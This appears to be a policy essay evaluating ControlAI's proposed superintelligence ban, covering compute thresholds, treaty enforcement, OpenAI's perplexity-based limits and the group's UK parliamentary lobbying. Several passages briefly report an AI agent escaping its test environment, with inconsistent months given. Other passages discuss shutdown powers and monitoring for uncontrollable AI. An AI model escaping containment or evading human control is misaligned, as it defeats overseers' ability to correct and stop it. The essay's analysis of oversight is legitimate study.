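Regulators also cannot measure general intelligence directly. Miotti admits this and compares it to studying heat before thermometers existed. Until better measures exist, ControlAI relies on proxies, mainly computing power. Miotti also proposed comparing AI systems with remote workers on the same tasks. A system that outperformed the workers would face the same rules as one that had crossed the compute threshold, no matter how little computing power was used to train it.

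Critics found these proxies too loose or too broad. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), a critique written for a policy research sprint, called some of the definitions vague and the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. A commenter on ControlAI's summary of *A Narrow Path* pointed out that "found systems" would include nearly all useful modern AI.

Imprecision does not rule out a ban. Drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol because police cannot measure impaired judgement, and these laws punish some drivers who would have got home safely. But ControlAI has much less evidence about where to set the limit. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so any limit has to include a safety margin of unknown size.

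### Timing, control and the common danger

The argument for a ban has four premises: superintelligence may come soon, nobody can control it, it would endanger everyone no matter where it was built, and states can enforce a ban.

A Narrow Path estimated in 2024 that superintelligence was three to 15 years away. The lower figure came partly from a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the upper one allowed for a slowdown in progress with current methods. Five months later, ControlAI wrote that artificial general intelligence might be only two to four years away. Both estimates draw on statements by company leaders, who have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Some of the plan's other evidence was also weak. A reader who checked its introduction judged about half the factual claims well supported, and found that the source for a claim about AI rivalling humanity was an article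 about giving ChatGPT an IQ test.

Miotti replies that the exact date matters little, because governments would struggle to prepare even in ten years. That is a good reason to start work on a treaty now, but a weaker one for accepting all the drawbacks of a ban immediately, which depends more on how close the danger is. Developments since 2024 have strengthened ControlAI's case that the danger is close. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back wide release of its Mythos model because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

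The second premise is about control. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Companies shape a model's behaviour mainly through rewards, which Miotti compares to training an unfamiliar animal with sweets and a stick. The animal may behave well during training, but the trainer still does not know what it will do elsewhere.

An optimist can answer that safety researchers may solve the problem in time, especially if they can study increasingly capable models. Miotti argues that capabilities are improving much faster than understanding, and that one company's solution would not stop a careless rival. The point about rivals holds even if research goes well, but it supports a rule that binds every company, such as a licence that requires proof of control. It supports a ban only if nobody can yet provide that proof.

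Some people doubt that the risk is large enough to justify either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that experts differ and reports that many put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. These figures are personal judgements that can't be based on a record of past cases. Still, even a tenth of that estimate would mean a 1% chance of a country losing its whole population, and no regulator would license a power station that carried such a risk. Sceptics need to show that the risk is very small, which is much harder than showing that the estimates are unreliable.

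If superintelligence is uncontrollable, the third premise follows easily, and no country gains by building it first. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that "the only winner is superintelligence". But a government may expect to control its own system. It would then see a chance at a decisive military and economic advantage, and a ban would seem to favor any rival willing to cheat. The treaty therefore depends on leaders in both Washington and Beijing accepting ControlAI's view that superintelligence can't be controlled, which is still disputed.

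### The price of stopping

A ban would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do, including medical discoveries that could save people alive today. Miotti answers that narrow AI can deliver much of this, and that at current rates AI would automate most human labour even without superintelligence.

This promise conflicts with ControlAI's own rules. An AI that could do most people's jobs would probably outperform remote workers, which Miotti treats as the sign that a system needs the tightest control. ControlAI also told the White House that AI that could match people at every economically valuable task would endanger national security. Separate tools might automate a lot of work without any of them being generally intelligent, but companies are building general agents because one system that can do many jobs is more useful. A ban strict enough to be safe would probably mean giving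 up more than Miotti suggests.

Some people object to the power that enforcement would give governments. Miotti points out that banning people from building nuclear weapons in their backyards has not produced a world dictatorship. Early limits might even protect privacy, because while dangerous AI needs huge data centres, inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings. If it spreads to ordinary computers, governments would have to watch everyone. How long dangerous AI will need huge data centres depends on how quickly AI becomes more efficient.

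### Whether states could enforce a ban

Miotti begins his case for enforcement with hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs. It uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Large data centres use as much electricity as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

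The 2024 plan would also limit the total computing power in each data centre. Inspectors could then work out how long a cheating government would need to train a forbidden model with the machines it had, a "breakout time" like those calculated for nuclear programmes. A government could get round the limit by spreading the work over many sites, but Miotti replied that slow connections between distant sites make this inefficient, and that chips could eventually report whether a training run had a licence.

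Even good inspections would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed agreement in which American auditors could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's AI chips were at monitored sites, and China would have similar access in the US. If a country had a million chips like Nvidia's H100, up to 15,000 could be unmonitored. At full speed, those 15,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about eight days. Such audits could prevent a secret project on the scale of the largest companies, but they could not enforce ControlAI's licensing threshold against a determined government.

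Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the plan, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. They would have fallen below the general reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 American order, since revoked, that the Institute for Law & AI discusses in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. ControlAI's lower threshold would cover any that used more than 10^25 operations, but it would treat a frontier model the same as a much weaker one from two years earlier.

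The gap would grow over a 20-year halt. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell fivefold each year, a model that first took 10^25 operations would need only 8 × 10^22 after three years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to license more and more universities and small firms. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could make computing power about a trillion times more effective. Taken literally, that means a good laptop could eventually train a model that first took 10^25 operations.

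The halt would also slow this progress. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limits on data centres would mean researchers could run fewer experiments. ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI would remove another source of better algorithms. *An International Agreement* would go further by prohibiting dangerous AI research. That closes the gap in principle, but research needs much less equipment than training and is harder to inspect. Miotti now warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. Compute limits could provide valuable time, but they are unlikely to provide 20 years on their own.

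Treaties on other dangerous technologies are only partly reassuring. Miotti cites the bans on biological weapons and human cloning, the IAEA's inspections, and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. But several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop their spread, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban. The world survived those failures, but by ControlAI's reasoning it would not survive a single superintelligence, so a treaty banning superintelligence would have to work better than the earlier ones.

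The plan relies on independent national regulators, but it would also have to work in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials have often protected favoured companies from national rules. International inspectors could make up for some of this, as they do in China's civil nuclear industry. Giftson T adds that states need stronger incentives to sign. The plan's main offer is a share of GUARD's discoveries, which would appeal more to countries without advanced AI companies than to the US or China, whose agreement matters most.

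### From a licensing plan to a treaty

By 2026 Miotti was presenting a simpler proposal. Miotti's June article in Persuasion leaves out the licences, the 20-year period and GUARD. In it, Miotti calls on the US to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban with other countries. Countries that joined the ban would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. In September Miotti repeated the call for a ban in TIME.

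An opinion article has little room for licensing rules, so leaving them out doesn't prove that ControlAI has abandoned them. But the emphasis has moved from how to build transformative AI safely to how little time is left to prevent superintelligence. The simpler message is easier to support, partly because it avoids questions about thresholds and definitions that supporters might disagree on.

As evidence of support, Miotti cites the Future of Life Institute's public statement of October 2025, which ControlAI promoted. Its signatories included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. It does not specify how governments would enforce the ban.

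In its own campaign, ControlAI asks lawmakers to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers in the "coalition for prohibition", but describes them as calling for binding limits "up to" a ban. Lawmakers can support such limits without supporting a ban, so their signatures are weaker evidence of support for prohibition than those on the institute's statement.

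### OpenAI's alternative

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

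This answers part of ControlAI's objection to responsible scaling policies, since the company would have to demonstrate safety before going further. Altman and Brockman also accept that one company cannot solve the problem alone. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

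Their preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its advantage over ControlAI's compute thresholds is that a model that improves through better algorithms gets a better score even if its training used no more computing power. The score may still not reflect abilities gained from tools or from more time to work on a problem. Developers learn the score only during training, so a limit on perplexity could stop a dangerous run partway through but could not identify it in advance.

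The two proposals differ most on what should happen when nobody can show that the next step is safe. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which in principle commits OpenAI to stopping. But as Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. ControlAI would make stopping the legal default and leave the decision to governments. OpenAI could support such a law and keep its own system of limits, because a regulator could use perplexity as one of the tests for a licence.

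## Lobbying lawmakers and what it has achieved

ControlAI lobbies lawmakers one by one and asks each to take a public position on superintelligence. It published this strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), in March 2025 after a trial in the UK. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes two steps. The first is to design policies that would stop superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, which ControlAI had done in *A Narrow Path*. The second is to inform everyone with a role in democratic decisions, from MPs and ministers to civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a stance on those policies. Any citizen or organisation can follow the plan without ControlAI.

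ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* sets four criteria for such a plan: it should address the whole problem, be open about its aims, make good use of extra resources and strengthen democratic institutions. Openness is a change from the deepfake campaign, which approached extinction risk through a more familiar harm. ControlAI now tells lawmakers about extinction risk directly, and reports that its staff often meet people who had never heard of it.

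ControlAI expects awareness to lead to national laws and then to a treaty. It argues that no country will take on the burden of enforcing a ban unless its leaders are convinced of the danger. That is probably right, but lawmakers who accept the danger may still prefer a different response.

### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI lobbies in five stages. It contacts a lawmaker without an introduction, offers a briefing, asks the lawmaker to sign its campaign statement, encourages them to speak publicly, and then helps them act in Parliament.

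Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, has reached the last stage. The first contact and the briefing happen in private, but his later steps are public. He signed the statement, and in March 2026 he proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that ControlAI had helped to draft. On 2 June he said in a debate on national emergencies that two kinds of emergency needed long-term planning: climate and nature, and AI and data centres. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) reproduces the speech. He then argued for a ban in PoliticsHome, writing that nobody would control a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods. In September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to ban superintelligent AI.

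Sobel has led both of the campaign's main attempts to change the law, which makes him its most active supporter in the Commons. Most signatories have agreed to much less than he has.

### What a signature means

The UK campaign statement, which ControlAI publishes with the names of its supporters, makes three claims:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
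- Specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The UK can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

The first claim is only about what other people have said, so a sceptic could sign it. The second commits signatories to the view that superintelligence is a threat whoever builds it. The third is a request for regulation, which could mean licences, safety tests or a duty to report incidents, and it does not mention a ban. Labour MPs can easily support this request because their party promised binding regulation in its 2024 election manifesto.

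Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's leading voices, has described aims that differ substantially from ControlAI's. In an interview with Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she said that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails, but she did not include a ban.

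ControlAI asks lawmakers for more in Germany and Canada than in Britain. Its German statement calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI evidently adapted the statement from its Canadian campaign, which also seeks a prohibition, because the English version says that "Canada should negotiate" the regime. Unlike a British signature, a Canadian or German one is therefore evidence of support for a ban. Miotti's "coalition for prohibition" of more than 150 lawmakers appears to include British signatories as well, since ControlAI counts more than 125 supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada.

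### Counting the supporters

ControlAI began briefing UK lawmakers in late 2024. More than 20 supported its campaign within three months, more than 100 by December 2025, and 125 by 5 May 2026. The last figure comes from a comparison of lobbying campaigns that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. ControlAI supplied their data on the campaign, but its published list of about 120 supporters from across the political parties supports the total.

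Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no power over national security and cannot pass a UK-wide law on AI. Scotland and Wales also held elections two days after the count, so some of their signatories may no longer be in office. The comparison puts ControlAI's support at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which seems too high. There are 650 MPs, roughly 800 peers and about 280 members of the devolved legislatures, so the share is nearer 7%.

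About 48.5% of lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign, compared with just over a third of those briefed in the 2025 trial. The newer rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, so it is a fair measure of what happens after a briefing. It is a weaker guide to Parliament as a whole, because lawmakers who agree to discuss extinction with an unfamiliar group are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email.

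Briefings also cannot explain every signature. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which at that rate would have produced about 78 signatures. Perhaps a third of the supporters signed in some other way, such as by replying to an email. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to messages from constituents.

### Debates and the shutdown amendment

The first results in Parliament were two debates in the House of Lords, both opened by peers who had signed the statement. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent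 AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support. Such debates end with a minister's reply and no vote, so they oblige the government to state a position but do not change the law.

On 18 March 2026, Sobel proposed adding NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to a cybersecurity bill that the government was already taking through Parliament. The amendment would have let ministers obtain the power to order data centres, or AI systems running in them, to be shut down during an emergency. A situation would have counted as an emergency only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to the problem, and there was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services.

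Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and an operator could challenge enforcement action in the High Court. The government would also report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI. The amendment describes such AI in the same words as ControlAI's German statement, which is strong evidence that the group helped draft the amendment.

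Eleven MPs co-sponsored NC12, and eight of them appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. This is the best evidence that signatures can lead to action. But the amendment would have done little to prevent superintelligence. It covered only AI systems already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An agent that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might not have been covered. Ministers could also have switched off data centres only in Britain, and the leading American and Chinese models run mostly elsewhere.

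Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed the proposal. MPs debated Sobel's clause, NC12, in the Commons on 16 June, along with many other amendments. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Sobel spoke. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote, all of which MPs rejected, and NC12 is not among them. The bill then passed the Commons, apparently without the clause. UK Parliament documents show that the bill was in committee in the Lords in September, so peers could still add a similar power.

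### The ban bill and the government's reply

Before NC12, ControlAI had tried to get its own legislation adopted. It hired parliamentary lawyers to write a full bill regulating frontier AI, presented it to the Prime Minister's office, and invited any willing MP to introduce it. The actor and broadcaster Stephen Fry publicly urged MPs to do so.

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in the UK and create powers to monitor and control AI. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent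 AI published by campaign group* (2026) says that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness.

By that standard the bill worked well. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement. Even if all the signatories were among the 93 Westminster supporters counted in May, roughly a quarter of those supporters did not sign. The real share is probably larger, since at least one signatory, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, is not on ControlAI's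 published list.

The government declined to support the bill. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of The Guardian's report, says ministers thought the approach was wrong but were exploring future interventions. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. That was a Friday, when bills of this type come after others with higher priority and often get no debate. It is unclear whether MPs discussed this one.

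Burnham has since moved closer to ControlAI's view of the danger. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that he hopes for a G20 deal in 2027, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

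The September letter had asked for an international agreement through the G20, which the prime minister is now partly pursuing, but ControlAI's influence on him is hard to establish. Burnham might well have reached the same position without the letter, because he had his own government's experts to advise him and said AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. An agreement to keep humans in control could also allow companies to build superintelligence if they claimed they could control it, which ControlAI wants to prevent.

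### Work in other countries

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings, where Miotti and Leahy testified alongside Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The German campaign also has one employee, but its statement names only one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. In the US, ControlAI had little more than one full-time employee and had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026. American politicians have since proposed strong measures, including a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in July. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to his office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats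 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The available evidence does not connect ControlAI to either bill.

### What polls can add

ControlAI also uses opinion polls to argue that the public agrees with it. TIME reported on a YouGov survey for the group in early 2025, and the newsletter led with another poll in March 2026. Ahmed also describes public support for controls as high but gives no figure.

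Such results depend heavily on wording because the subject is unfamiliar. lgonza notes that few members of the public recognised the possibility of superintelligence when the lobbying began. Many people would therefore form an opinion while reading the question, based on its description. Support for a ban will probably be higher if the question mentions warnings of extinction than if it also mentions new medicines or competition with China. Ministers could still infer from a large majority that regulation is unlikely to be unpopular, but not that voters care enough to change their vote, which is usually what persuades a government to act.

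### Does fast recruitment change the law?

lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns, including the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership and Results UK, an anti-poverty group. They concluded that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most resource-efficient. Two environmental campaigns provide the most useful tests. Zero Hour is a small organisation that has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. Friends of the Earth ran the Big Ask from 2005 to demand a law on climate change.

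| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | About 3 | None |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | None |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI recruited about 70 supporters a year at Westminster, against 45 for Zero Hour. The claim that it was more efficient is weaker, because it recruited about 23 a year for each member of its parliamentary staff, while Zero Hour recruited between 22 and 45. Zero Hour's average also covers more than five years, and a campaign probably recruits faster at the start, when it can still approach its most sympathetic lawmakers. Counting only MPs, ControlAI was slower than the People's Pledge, which recruited 87 in a year.

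ControlAI did have a harder start than Zero Hour, as lgonza argues. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas hardly any politician had spoken about extinction from AI when ControlAI started. But lgonza overstates the disadvantage by saying that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts. Its deepfake campaign had ended only months earlier, and some of the legislators who supported that campaign also signed the new statement.

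None of this shows that quick recruitment leads to legislation. The Big Ask's supporters in the Commons had only signed an early day motion, which takes little effort or political risk. But they made up 64% of MPs, around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. The government put a climate bill in its legislative programme 18 months after the campaign began. Zero Hour has persuaded more than twice as many MPs and peers as ControlAI to support a specific bill, but the bill has not passed.

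lgonza and their co-author accept that it remains to be seen whether ControlAI's support will produce policy. They nevertheless recommend funding the group as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That recommendation requires a link between signatures and laws that their comparison does not establish.

ControlAI's own figures, drawn from government records, suggest that it has little access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the records show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The group presents this as a measure of the opposition it faces. It also reflects ControlAI's choice to concentrate on backbench MPs and peers, who are easier to meet but have little control over which bills Parliament has time to pass.
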